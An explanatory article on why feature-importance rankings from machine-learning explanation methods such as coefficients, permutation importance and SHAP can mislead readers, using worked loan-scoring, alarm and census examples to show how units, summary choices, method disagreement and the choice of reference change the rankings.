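# Why a ranking of feature importances can mislead the people who read it

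## What an importance ranking is and what readers take it to say

A feature importance ranking lists a machine-learning model's inputs in order of how much the model depends on each one. A program calculates a number for every input, puts the largest at the top and usually draws the result as a bar chart. People use these charts to explain models that are too complicated to read directly. Engineers consult them while building a model, and a doctor or a loan officer may see one beside the model's output.

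The number behind each bar is precisely defined, but the word "important" is not. Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024), in *RankingSHAP*, observe that researchers often don't say clearly what it means for one input to be more important than another. Readers then supply their own meaning, and they can form a false belief about the model even when the numbers are correct.

### Models, features and predictions

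A model is a rule that turns facts about a case, called features, into an output. In machine learning, a computer finds the rule by fitting it to past cases. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a study of how to explain AI to people without technical training, defines a feature as a piece of information that describes the input, and gives the example of an estate agent who describes a house by its size, location and age. Features may also be words in a text or single pixels in an image. Any output is called a prediction, even when it has nothing to do with the future, such as the name of the bird in a photograph.

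Suppose a lender scores loan applicants like this:

score = 50 + 2 × income − 3 × debt + 1 × history

Income is in tens of thousands, debt is in tenths of income, and history is the number of years the applicant has had credit. An applicant who earns 40,000, owes four tenths of that and has two years of credit history has the values 4, 4 and 2. The score is 50 + 8 − 12 + 2 = 48.

Anyone can understand the lender's model from its formula, without a special tool. Explanation tools exist mainly for models like neural networks, which have no formula that a person could understand. The lender's formula is still useful for studying these tools, because anyone can check their results by hand.

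A local explanation concerns a single prediction, such as why this applicant scored 48, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves over a whole set of cases. The same tool often produces both, and the two charts can look nearly identical.

### Three ways to score a feature

The simplest importance score is the size of a feature's coefficient, the number that multiplies the feature in the formula. The lender's coefficients, ignoring plus and minus signs, are 3 for debt, 2 for income and 1 for history, so the ranking is debt, income, history. This score is global, because the coefficients are the same for every applicant, and calculating it requires only the formula. It works only for models that have coefficients.

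Permutation importance works for any model, but it requires cases with known outcomes, such as past borrowers who did or did not repay. The analyst measures the model's error on those cases, then shuffles one column, say debt, so that each borrower receives some other borrower's debt but keeps their own income and history. The analyst then runs the same model on the shuffled data, without retraining it, and takes the rise in error as the importance of debt.

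Shuffling is random, so analysts usually repeat it and average. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a page of documentation for a widely used programming library, has the procedure in terms of a performance score, where higher is better:

importance of feature j = s − (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

Here s is the model's score on the intact data, and s₁ to s_K are its scores after each of K separate shuffles of feature j. The worked example on the same page uses a model of diabetes with an R² of 0.356 on patients held back from training, which means it accounts for 35.6% of the variation in their outcomes. An importance ranking sorts the features by how much shuffling each one lowers this score on average. Over 30 shuffles, the average drop is 0.204 for a blood measurement labelled s5, 0.176 for body mass index, 0.088 for blood pressure and 0.056 for sex.

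The idea goes back to Leo Breiman's work on random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, formally defined it as the model's expected error with the feature scrambled, divided by its ordinary expected error. A ratio of 2 means that scrambling doubles the error, and a ratio of 1 means that it has no effect. For a single model and a single measure of error, ranking features by this ratio gives the same order as ranking them by the difference between the two errors, because the ordinary error is the same for every feature. Fisher and colleagues called the ratio "model reliance" rather than "importance" to make clear that they meant how much a model depends on a feature for its accuracy.

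A SHAP value is a local score that gives a feature's share of the difference between one prediction and a reference prediction, usually the average prediction over some set of cases. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method as SHapley Additive exPlanations. It is based on a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a payout among players who earned it together.

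In an example from Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Shapley Values*, a model predicts a price of €300,000 for an apartment, while its average prediction for all apartments is €310,000. The nearby park contributes €30,000, the floor area €10,000, the second-floor location nothing and a ban on cats −€50,000. These contributions add up to −€10,000, the difference between this prediction and the average.

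A program finds such contributions by starting from the average prediction and filling in the apartment's real values one feature at a time, recording how much the prediction changes at each step. Most models cannot run with missing values, so the program uses values from another apartment in the data for features it has not yet filled in. In one step of Molnar's example, the park and the floor area are already filled in. The model predicts €320,000 with "cats allowed" taken from another apartment and €310,000 with the real ban, so the ban contributes −€10,000 in that step. The SHAP value is an average over many such steps.

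The method averages over orders because the order in which the program fills in the features can change the result. Suppose the lender also took 4 points off anyone who both earned under 50,000 and owed more than three tenths of their income, and that our applicant met both conditions while the average applicant met neither. The score then drops by those 4 points only once the program has filled in both income and debt, so the whole drop is attributed to whichever it fills in second. Neither order is better justified, so the method averages over them and attributes 2 points to each feature.

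In general, for a model with p features, the SHAP value of feature j is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

F is the full set of features, S is any group of them that leaves out j, and v(S) is the model's expected prediction when only the features in S have their real values. The square bracket is the change in the prediction when j joins S. The fraction in front weights that change by the proportion of the p! possible orders of adding features in which exactly the members of S come before j. With three features, the weight is 1/3 when j goes in first, 1/6 for each of the two cases where one other feature goes in before it, and 1/3 when it goes in last. The sum covers every possible S, and the number of groups doubles with each extra feature, so programs often estimate the value from a sample.

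For the lender's original formula all this work collapses into one line. In a linear model, one that just multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results, a feature moves the score by the same amount whenever it goes in. Lundberg and Lee show that if the features are also independent of one another, then

SHAP value = coefficient × (applicant's value − reference value)

Here, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient, sign included, times the difference between the applicant's value and the feature's average over the reference cases. If the average applicant has an income of 5, a debt of 2 and a history of 3, that applicant scores 57. Our applicant's SHAP value is −3 × (4 − 2) = −6 for debt, 2 × (4 − 5) = −2 for income, and 1 × (2 − 3) = −1 for history. These add up to −9, the difference between our applicant's score of 48 and the average applicant's 57.

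### How a tool turns local scores into a global list

SHAP values belong to individual predictions, yet the chart that most people meet is a single list for the whole model. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, describe how common tools produce it. The program computes the SHAP values for every case in the training data, drops the minus signs, averages the results for each feature and sorts the averages. In symbols, the global score of feature j over n cases is

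$$I_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_j^{(i)}\bigr|$$

where the upright bars mean "size, ignoring the sign". Suppose the lender has only three applicants, whose averages are the reference values above.

| Applicant (income, debt, history) | Score | SHAP, debt | SHAP, income | SHAP, history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (4, 4, 2) | 48 | −6 | −2 | −1 |
| B (7, 1, 3) | 64 | +3 | +4 | 0 |
| C (4, 1, 4) | 59 | +3 | −2 | +1 |
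| Average size | | 4.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |

The global list ranks debt first, then income, then history. If the program kept the signs, each column would average to zero, because these applicants are also the reference group. Without signs, the bar for debt has a length of 4 but doesn't show that debt lowered one score and raised two. An individual applicant's ranking can also differ from the global one, as it does for applicant B, where income contributed more than debt.

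According to SHAP's *bar plot* documentation, the global chart shows the average absolute SHAP value for each feature, with at most ten bars unless the user asks for more. The local chart for one case shows that case's feature values beside the feature names.

Okeson and colleagues call these global lists "makeshift" because the underlying method was meant for single predictions, and they show how much the ranking depends on the choice of average. They trained a model on US census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains came third in the usual list, with an average score of 0.73, compared with 0.43 for weekly working hours. But capital gains were among the three most influential features for only 20% of the people in the data, while working hours were for 34%. The usual average can therefore rank a feature that strongly affects predictions for a minority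 above one that moderately affects predictions for many more people.

### From "first on the list" to "the model relies on it most"

A reader who sees debt at the top of the lender's chart will probably conclude that the model relies on debt more than on anything else. Specialists use much the same words. Scikit-learn's documentation states that shuffling a feature determines "how much the model relies" on it.

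Jin and colleagues saw people make this inference when they interviewed 32 adults from the Vancouver area who had no technical training. They showed the participants cards with different kinds of explanation for four tasks, including pricing a house and estimating the risk of diabetes. All the participants intuitively understood a chart of feature importance, and one said it conveyed "how much weight AI is giving to each of the factors". The charts had placeholder content instead of a working model's output, so the interviews are evidence of how people read this kind of chart, but they didn't test whether people read a particular one correctly.

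Experienced developers also depend on the lists. Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten of them, and all ten used global rankings somewhere in their work, although the interviewers had not set out to ask about rankings. The developers used the rankings to get an overall sense of a model, check that the top features were the ones they expected, decide which features to study more closely and tell other people what the model had learned. Several knew that the averaging could cause problems. One called ranking by importance a "somewhat arbitrary way to do things" but still thought it worth a look to check that the model was using reasonable features.

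Those ten had years of practice, and most readers do not. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, write that outputs like SHAP's presuppose a statistical literacy that their intended audiences, such as decision makers and regulators, typically lack. Part of what a reader has to bring is a set of premises that a bare list of names and bars does not contain. The step from "debt is first" to "the model relies most on debt", and from there to any practical use of that belief, needs five of them:

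1. The score measures what the reader cares about. A coefficient is a number of points per unit of a feature, permutation importance is a loss of accuracy, and a SHAP value is a share of one prediction's distance from a reference. "Relies on" could mean any of these.

2. The reader knows the reference. The −6 for debt compares our applicant with someone who owes two tenths of their income, and a different comparison can put the features in a different order.

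3. The feature's name picks out one quantity. "Debt" in the lender's formula is a proportion of income. Somebody who sees only the label may well think of the total amount owed.

4. The order is determined. The reader assumes that the data and the method settle which feature belongs on top, so that another run or an equally good model would not reverse it. Correlated features, which carry overlapping information, are one reason to doubt this.

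5. Rank implies an effect. On this premise, changing the top feature would change the outcome, and by more than changing any other. One of the participants in Jin and colleagues' study saw body weight above exercise in a chart of diabetes risk and decided to concentrate on eating differently instead of "going to the gym everyday".

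## Whether the score measures output, accuracy or something else

A feature can matter to a model because it changes the output, because it makes the output more accurate, or because its value helps guarantee a particular prediction regardless of the other features. Most importance scores measure only one of these, and different scores can rank different features first. *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* (2020) describes most methods as either changing something and recording the effect on the model's accuracy or output, or reading the fitted model's parameters directly.

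### Coefficients depend on units

In the lender's formula, the coefficients rank debt (3) above income (2) and history (1). Suppose the lender records credit history in decades instead of years. An applicant with two years of history now has the value 0.2, so the coefficient has to rise from 1 to 10 for history to add the same 2 points. Every applicant gets the same score as before, but the ranking becomes history, debt, income.

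The other two scores don't change with the unit. Our first applicant's SHAP value for history is 10 × (0.2 − 0.3) = −1, just as it was in years, and shuffling the column lowers accuracy by the same amount. The coefficients are comparable only if one unit of each feature is a comparable amount.

Analysts often correct for this by multiplying each coefficient by the feature's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. For the three applicants in the earlier table, this gives 4.2 for debt, 2.8 for income and 0.8 for history, whatever the units. But the corrected score also depends on who the applicants are, so debt would score zero if they all owed the same share of their income.

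### A feature can move the output without improving it

Suppose the lender's program also flips a coin for each applicant, adding 5 points for heads and subtracting 5 for tails. The coin's average contribution is zero, so its SHAP value is +5 for some applicants and −5 for the others, and the average size of those values is 5. The coin therefore ranks first in the global list, above debt at 4.0, even though it has nothing to do with whether anyone repays.

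Permutation importance puts it last. Shuffling the coin column gives each applicant somebody else's coin flip, which is no less informative about repayment than their own. To see this in symbols, let y be the outcome the score is meant to predict, g the score without the coin and c the coin's ±5. Because c is independent of everything else and averages zero, the expected squared error is

$$E\bigl[(y-g-c)^2\bigr]=E\bigl[(y-g)^2\bigr]+25$$

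The shuffled coin has the same properties, so the error after shuffling is also E[(y − g)²] + 25. The expected difference is zero, although any one shuffle may give a slightly positive or negative difference.

Both results are correct. An applicant who was denied a loan because of a coin flip would want the SHAP list, because the permutation list doesn't show that the coin had any influence. Although its permutation importance is zero, the coin adds 25 to the squared error, which the lender could avoid by deleting the coin from the model.

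Useful features can change places too. In a linear model with independent features, suppose the model gives a feature the coefficient β, while the outcome really changes by b for each unit of it. Under squared error,

expected permutation importance = 2 × β × b × variance of the feature

Suppose two features each have a variance of 1. The model gives the first a coefficient of 3 when the true value is 1, and it gives the second the correct coefficient of 2. A one-unit change in the first feature moves the output by 3, compared with 2 for the second, but the first has a lower permutation importance, 6 compared with 8. If a coefficient has the opposite sign to the true value, the feature's importance is negative, because the model predicts better when the feature is shuffled.

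Ordinary training can produce a model whose output depends on a feature unrelated to the outcome. *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests* describes simulations with five features, at most one of which was related to the outcome. Across 100 fitted forests, SHAP inflated the importance of uninformative features that had many distinct values. A forest can fit chance patterns in such features, and its output then changes with them.

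Some researchers report both scores, as in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), a study of cooperation in groups.

### One set of SHAP values, several rankings

Even after an analyst chooses SHAP, the global ranking depends on how a program summarises the local scores. Suppose feature A contributes 1 point, up or down, in each of 100 cases, while feature B contributes 10 points in five cases and nothing in the other 95.

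| Summary | A | B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean size | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| Square root of the mean square | 1 | 2.2 | B |
| Largest size | 1 | 10 | B |
| Share of cases where it contributes more | 95% | 5% | A |

Someone who wants to know what drives a typical prediction should put A first. An auditor looking for people whom the model treats unusually would want B first, but the standard chart of mean sizes would put B second, and with fifty features in the model might leave it out. Ranking by the maximum, however, can put a feature first because of a single mistyped value.

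Okeson and colleagues studied what developers do when they can see several of these rankings. In their preliminary survey of ten developers, some had already complained that the mean hides features that are rarely present but have a large influence when they are. Seven of the ten came back for interviews of about an hour. Each first saw the usual ranking by mean size, with plots of the individual features' scores. They then saw a second version that added three more rankings:

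- the range, which is the highest SHAP value minus the lowest
- the typical range, which leaves out the top and bottom 5% of values
- the share of cases in which the feature was among the three most influential

Four participants worked with the census income model. Three others, who regularly handled medical data, worked with a model of the risk of death. After each version, the interviewers asked participants what the model had learned, how they would explain it to a non-developer and what they would check next if debugging it.

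The rankings differed considerably. In the income model, capital losses ranked eighth by mean size but second by range, because a few people had extremely large losses. In the health model, red and white blood cell counts both had a wide range, but only the white cell count also ranked high by typical range, probably because the red cell count strongly affected only a few patients.

Three participants looked for features that ranked high on every list and became more confident about those. Five looked into where the lists disagreed. One of them had seen the usual ranking and named capital gains as influential, then worked out from the other rankings that outliers had pulled up the mean. Another followed up a ranking and found a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is hardly realistic and suggested missing or mistyped data.

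The extra lists also made people less sure of themselves. One participant said, "I'm not sure which one to trust", and another said the lists had widened their "confidence intervals" on each feature's importance. Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this, because most participants had based their first answers on a handful of top features. The first version already contained plots of the full distribution of scores, but these had not prevented overconfidence. Participants worried that comparing lists would take too long in everyday work.

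The study shows that extra rankings can help experienced people find real problems in a model or its data. It is weaker evidence that those rankings improve understanding, because the interviewers did not score whether the later answers were more accurate. Every participant also saw the usual ranking first, so some of their doubt may have come from looking at the same model a second time.

### Features that cannot change the prediction

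*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) argues that SHAP can misdescribe even a single prediction. The paper uses formal logic to define which features are relevant to a prediction. A group of features is sufficient if holding them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. The group is minimal if removing any feature from it makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient group, and irrelevant otherwise.

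One of their examples has four yes-or-no inputs, which are easier to follow as an alarm's mute switch and three sensors. The alarm sounds (output 1) only if the mute switch is off and exactly one sensor is on. In the case to explain, all four inputs are off and the alarm is silent (output 0). The three sensors together are sufficient, because with all of them off the alarm stays silent whatever the mute switch does. No smaller group is sufficient, since any sensor left free could come on and set off the alarm. The sensors are therefore relevant and the mute switch is irrelevant.

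To find the mute switch's SHAP value, treat all sixteen combinations of inputs as equally likely. Three of them sound the alarm, so the average output is 3/16 before the program fills in anything. The effect of filling in "mute off" depends on how many sensors the program has already filled in:

| Sensors already filled in | Average output before | Average output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
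| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | +3/16 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| Three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mute switch is equally likely to be added at each of these four points, so its SHAP value is the average of the changes, about 0.172. Each sensor scores about −0.120. The irrelevant mute switch ranks first because, while any sensor is unknown, an alarm is more likely with the mute off.

Marques-Silva and Huang then checked every Boolean function of four inputs, apart from the two whose output never changes. In 61.7% of the 65,534 functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in at least one of the function's sixteen possible cases, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature came first outright in at least one case. As shares of all individual cases, the figures are about 10% and 0.16%. They also counted every function equally, which doesn't reflect the mix of models people train,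 so these figures don't indicate how often the problem occurs in practice. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that for any even number of inputs from four up, there is a function and a case where an irrelevant feature has a non-zero score and a relevant one scores zero.

The published version of the argument, *Explainability is Not a Game*, includes a more familiar example. A college uses a model to predict how many extracurricular activities each student has. The model predicts one activity for every honors student, while for other students the number depends on their home and field of study. For an honors student from a city who studies science, honors status alone guarantees the prediction. Yet in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) calculate that its SHAP value is 0, compared with 0.083 for the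 urban home and −0.5 for the field of study. Adding honors status lowers the average prediction when the field of study is unknown and raises it when the field is known, and these changes cancel out.

In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang concluded that using Shapley values for explanation was "fundamentally flawed". Later papers from the same line of research, including *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *The Explanation Game* (2025), trace the fault more narrowly to the use of an average output as the value function, the v(S) in the SHAP formula. Létoffé and colleagues replace that average with a function that equals 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it isn't, and keep Shapley's averaging over orders. With this function, each of the alarm's sensors scores 1/3, its mute switch scores 0, and the student's honors status scores 1.

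The examples therefore show that a share of the average output is a poor guide to which features could change a prediction. They don't show that Shapley's averaging is wrong, or that SHAP divides up the average output incorrectly. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that the choice of value function often matters most in a Shapley-based score. They say that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually "ill-posed", because the answer depends on which mathematical properties one wants an explanation to have.

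The replacement also has drawbacks. In the lender's original formula, a change in any feature changes the score, so only fixing all three guarantees a score of exactly 48. Debt, income and history would each get 1/3, even though a unit of debt counts three times as much as a year of history. Létoffé and colleagues allow two outputs to count as the same if they are within a tolerance, but then the ranking depends on the tolerance.

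They also compared the two kinds of score on eleven datasets, measuring the overlap between the top five features on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises and about 0 for a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. They say the results show essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the irises but fair for several other datasets.

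### When explanation methods disagree

Data scientists had seen explanation methods conflict well before anyone measured the problem systematically. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one said the raw scores from different methods were not directly comparable. Many still counted it as a disagreement when the methods produced different top features or ordered them differently.

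It is hard to justify expecting the methods to agree if they measure different things. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods. Two of them, KernelSHAP and LIME, test the model on altered inputs. KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values, while LIME fits a small linear model around one case and reports its coefficients. The other four use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes slightly. The plain Gradient method reports this rate, and SmoothGrad averages it over slightly altered copies of the case. Gradient × Input multiplies the rate by the feature's value. Integrated Gradients averages the rate along a path from a reference input to the case, then multiplies that average by the difference in the feature's value between the two.

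For a linear model these can be worked out by hand. Applicant B had an income of 7, a debt of 1 and a history of 3.

| Method | Income | Debt | History | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | 2 | −3 | 1 | Debt |
| Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients from zero | 14 | −3 | 3 | Income |
| SHAP | 4 | 3 | 0 | Income |

All of these figures are correct. The figure for debt changes sign in the last row because SHAP compares B's debt with the average of 2 instead of with zero.

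The experiments produced the same grouping. Krishna and colleagues trained a neural network on COMPAS, a dataset that describes American criminal defendants using seven features. Gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different groups disagreed strongly. Methods generally disagreed more when there were more features. On a model that sorts news by topic, most pairs of methods placed fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words at the same rank.

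The methods sometimes agreed. When the features were whole segments of a photograph, the rankings from LIME and KernelSHAP had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order. But the rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of explanations for the COMPAS model and asked which they would rely on when the two differed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements where it was an option, and Gradient × Input in 7.0%. About a third of their reasons were that one method was inherently better, for instance because of its theory or because it was newer. Another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky, because people often consult an explanation to find out whether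 the model has learned something they didn't expect.

Fourteen participants said they had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven had a personal rule for choosing a method, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and two suggested using another measure, such as how faithfully an explanation matches the model. The samples were small and the study is from 2022, so these proportions may not describe practitioners now.

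Later researchers have looked for the causes of disagreement. *GRANITE* (2026) traces it to how methods treat interacting and correlated features, and divides the data into regions where these differences matter less. The model can also cause disagreement, since models that make the same predictions can have different SHAP values, a problem that *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) investigates. *XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement as a way to learn about the model, much as five of Okeson and colleagues' developers did.

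*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model itself so that explanation methods agree about it more often. Readers then face fewer conflicting lists, but *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) warns that methods that agree can still be "jointly wrong". If the lender's coin flip were a feature with the values +1 and −1, its coefficient and its average SHAP size would both be 5. Both lists would put the coin flip first, even though it does not help to predict repayment.

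## The reference a score is measured against

Our loan applicant's three SHAP values together explain why the applicant scored 48 rather than 57, the average applicant's score. A bare ranking leaves out the 57, so readers can't see what the applicant's score is being compared with.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites Miller's review of social science research, which found that people explain events with contrastive statements, saying why one thing happened rather than another. In conversation the comparison can go unspoken. When one person asks another why a train was late, both assume it should have been on time. But a person looking at a bar chart shares no such assumption with the analyst who made it.

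### One applicant, two references

Our applicant has an income of 4, a debt of 4 and a history of 2. Suppose the lender approves only people who score at least 60 and turns this applicant down. To explain the decision, an analyst could compare the applicant with everyone who applied, whose average income is 4, average debt 3 and average history 8. The analyst could instead use only the people who just passed, whose averages are 8, 2 and 3.

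The lender's formula scores the first set of averages at 50 + 8 − 9 + 8 = 57 and the second at 50 + 16 − 6 + 3 = 63. Because the model is linear, each SHAP value is again the coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value.

| Reference | Income | Debt | History | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 2 × (4 − 4) = 0 | −3 × (4 − 3) = −3 | 1 × (2 − 8) = −6 | −9 |
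| Applicants who just passed | 2 × (4 − 8) = −8 | −3 × (4 − 2) = −6 | 1 × (2 − 3) = −1 | −15 |

Both sums are right, since 48 − 57 = −9 and 48 − 63 = −15. The applicant and the model are the same in both rows, but history ranks first when the reference is all applicants and last when it is only those who just passed, while income moves from last to first.

Debt can also rank first, as it did with the earlier reference of 5, 2 and 3. That reference also scored 57, the same as the average of all applicants here, so printing the reference's score beside the chart would not be enough to show which reference was used. A reader needs the reference's feature values, or at least a description of the group they came from.

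A little algebra shows how far a change of reference can move the bars. If β is a feature's coefficient, x the applicant's value, and r and r′ the old and new reference values, then

β(x − r′) − β(x − r) = β(r − r′)

Switching the reference from all applicants to those who just passed lowers everyone's income contribution by 8 and debt contribution by 3, and raises everyone's history contribution by 5. The shifts are the same for everyone because the applicant's own value cancels out of the difference. In a model with interactions between features, the shifts can differ from one applicant to the next.

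Changing the reference can also change a global ranking. Debt ranked first in the earlier global list, which compared applicants A, B and C with the group's own averages. When the same three are compared with applicants who just passed, their income contributions become −8, −2 and −8, with an average size of 6.0. Debt stays at 4.0 and history at 0.7, so income now ranks first.

### Why a feature the model uses can score zero

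Income scores 0 against all applicants because this applicant earns the average amount. The model still uses income, and another 10,000 a year would add 2 points to the score. A reader could wrongly conclude from the missing bar that the lender ignores income.

In *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, Främling (2023) distinguishes a feature's importance from its influence. He calls a feature important if changing its value can change the output a lot compared with changing other features. In a linear model whose features share a scale, importance is the size of the coefficient. He calls a SHAP value a measure of influence, which is defined only relative to a chosen reference.

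His example is a student's average grade, in which each course counts in proportion to its credits. The credits are the importance of each course, but influence is defined only when the student is compared with other students. Suppose one course counts for two thirds of the grade and another for one third, and a student gets 80% in both. If the rest of the class averages 80% in the large course and 60% in the small one, the student's lead of 6.7 points comes entirely from the small course, and the large course has no influence on it.

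A contribution of zero can also result from differences that cancel out. Suppose half of all applicants earn 20,000 and the other half 60,000, for an average of 40,000. Our applicant gains 4 points from income when compared with any lower earner and loses 4 when compared with any higher earner. The average contribution of income is therefore zero, even though income makes a difference of 4 points in every comparison.

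Merrick and Taly found a case of this in *The Explanation Game*, a 2019 paper separate from the 2025 one of the same name. They trained a model to predict hourly bicycle rentals and explained one prediction of 210 rentals. Measured against the whole dataset, temperature contributed 47 rentals and the hour of the day only 3. But when they compared the prediction with other hours one at a time, the hour of the day contributed most in over 60% of the comparisons. It raised the prediction relative to some hours and lowered it relative to others. Merrick and Taly advise analysts to look at the spread of these contributions before relying on the average.

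### Single inputs, zeros and black images

The simplest reference is a single input. The aim in many methods is to find a neutral input, meaning one that contains no information. Merrick and Taly's examples are an all-black image for a model that classifies pictures and an empty text for a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative.

For the lender, the equivalent would be someone with no income, no debt and no credit history, whom the formula gives 50 points. Compared with this reference, our applicant gets +8 for income, −12 for debt and +2 for history, a total difference of −2. Debt ranks first, and history now counts in the applicant's favour although it is six years shorter than the average applicant's. These contributions show how our applicant differs from a person with zero on every feature, who is an unusual applicant.

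The meaning of zero also depends on the units and scaling of the data. Zero degrees is the freezing point of water in Celsius but far below freezing in Fahrenheit. Analysts often rescale features so that each has an average of zero, and a reference of zero is then the average case. Two people who both say they used "the zero reference" may therefore have made different comparisons.

Black images have a related problem, which an image of four pixels is enough to show. Let each pixel have a brightness of 0 for black or 1 for white, and let the model's output measure darkness:

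darkness = 4 − (sum of the four brightnesses)

The image being explained has two black pixels, which are part of a bird, and two white pixels, which are sky. Its darkness is 2.

| Reference image | Its darkness | Each bird pixel | Each sky pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| All black | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| All white | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| All mid-grey (0.5) | 2 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

With a black reference, the bird scores zero even though it makes the image dark, because replacing a black pixel with a black pixel changes nothing. Only the sky gets a score. With a white reference, only the bird gets a score, and with a grey one, all four pixels get scores of equal size. A person who sees the black-reference scores as a heat map, with the sky lit up and the bird blank, could conclude that the model ignores the bird.

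Any method that multiplies by the difference between the input and the reference, including Integrated Gradients, gives a score of zero to a pixel that matches the reference, however sensitive the model is to that pixel. Black may be a sensible reference for images of bright objects on a dark background, such as some medical scans, but it is a poor one for explaining why a model recognised a black bird.

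### Groups of cases

A program can also compare a case with many references and average the results. Merrick and Taly prove that this is what several existing methods already do. If φ(x; r) is a feature's SHAP value when case x has the single reference r, then its value against a whole group D is

$$\phi(x;D)=E_{r\sim D}\bigl[\phi(x;r)\bigr]$$

where the right-hand side is the average over references r drawn from D. The methods differ in how they choose D. The proof doesn't cover the version of SHAP that fills in missing features according to their correlation with the known ones.

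Their example is a model that recommends applicants to a moving company. It outputs 1 ("hire") for men who are good at lifting and 0 ("no hire") for everyone else. Among the applicants, 10% are women who aren't good at lifting, 40% are men who aren't, and 50% are men who are. The output to explain is the 1 given to a man who lifts well.

Against a woman who isn't a good lifter, he needs both of his features to reach 1. Whichever feature the program fills in second gets the whole point, so each gets 0.5 on average. Against a man who isn't a good lifter, lifting gets the whole point and sex gets nothing. Against another man who lifts well, there is no difference to explain. Weighting these results by the three groups' sizes gives

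sex = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

lifting = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.45

Other methods score the same man against different reference groups. One draws sex and lifting ability separately from the applicants, as if the two were unrelated. Another treats every possible combination as equally common, including women who lift well, although no such women applied.

| Reference group | Average output | Sex | Lifting |
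|---|---|---|---|
| The actual applicants | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| Sex and lifting drawn separately | 0.45 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| All four combinations equally common | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The model treats its two requirements identically, but only the last row gives them equal scores. Sex scores low in the first row because 90% of the applicants are men, so being a man rarely distinguishes this applicant from the others. The low score correctly describes how he compares with the pool, but it would mislead someone checking for discrimination, because the model rejects every woman. That person should compare him with a woman who lifts well, which gives sex a score of 1 and lifting a score of 0.

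A reference that treats all possible values as equally common doesn't depend on who applied, but it can produce misleading scores. Merrick and Taly show this with another model, which predicts high earners from census data. The model gave a well-educated person a surprisingly low prediction, about 0.06. When Merrick and Taly drew reference values evenly from each feature's whole range, capital gains received a score of −0.79, and no other feature scored more than 0.04 in either direction. The person had no capital gains, and neither did over 90% of the people in the data. But drawing evenly gave almost every reference a capital gain, often a huge one.

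They then compared the person with real people from the data and sorted those people into five clusters, so that comparisons within a cluster gave similar contributions.

| Reference group | Share of the data | Average prediction | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 0.24 | Marital status, −0.10 |
| Cluster 1 | 10.2% | 0.67 | Marital status, −0.28 |
| Cluster 2 | 55.3% | 0.04 | Age, +0.02 |
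| Cluster 3 | 4.4% | 0.99 | Capital gains, −0.70 |
| Cluster 4 | 28.0% | 0.31 | Marital status, −0.21 |
| Cluster 5 | 2.1% | 0.67 | Education, −0.47 |

The usual comparison with everyone ranks marital status first and puts education close to zero, at −0.01. Over half of the people in that comparison are in cluster 2, whose predictions are about as low as this person's, so comparing with them explains almost nothing. Clusters 1 and 5 have the same average prediction, 0.67, but comparing with each puts a different feature first, just as two references with a score of 57 gave our loan applicant different rankings. The clusters help find such patterns, but an analyst still has to decide which of them is relevant to the reader.

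Scores measured against a group also depend partly on chance, because programs often save time by using a sample of the group. In the bicycle model, the hour of the day scored −10 rentals with 100 randomly chosen references and 3 with the full set. A chart that names its reference group should also give the sample size.

### Would a standard reference settle the matter?

Researchers could agree on a standard reference and build it into every tool. Charts from different lenders would then be easier to compare, and analysts couldn't pick the reference that gives the most convenient ranking. Without one, a lender that preferred not to discuss income with our applicant could compare that person with all applicants, because income then drops off the list.

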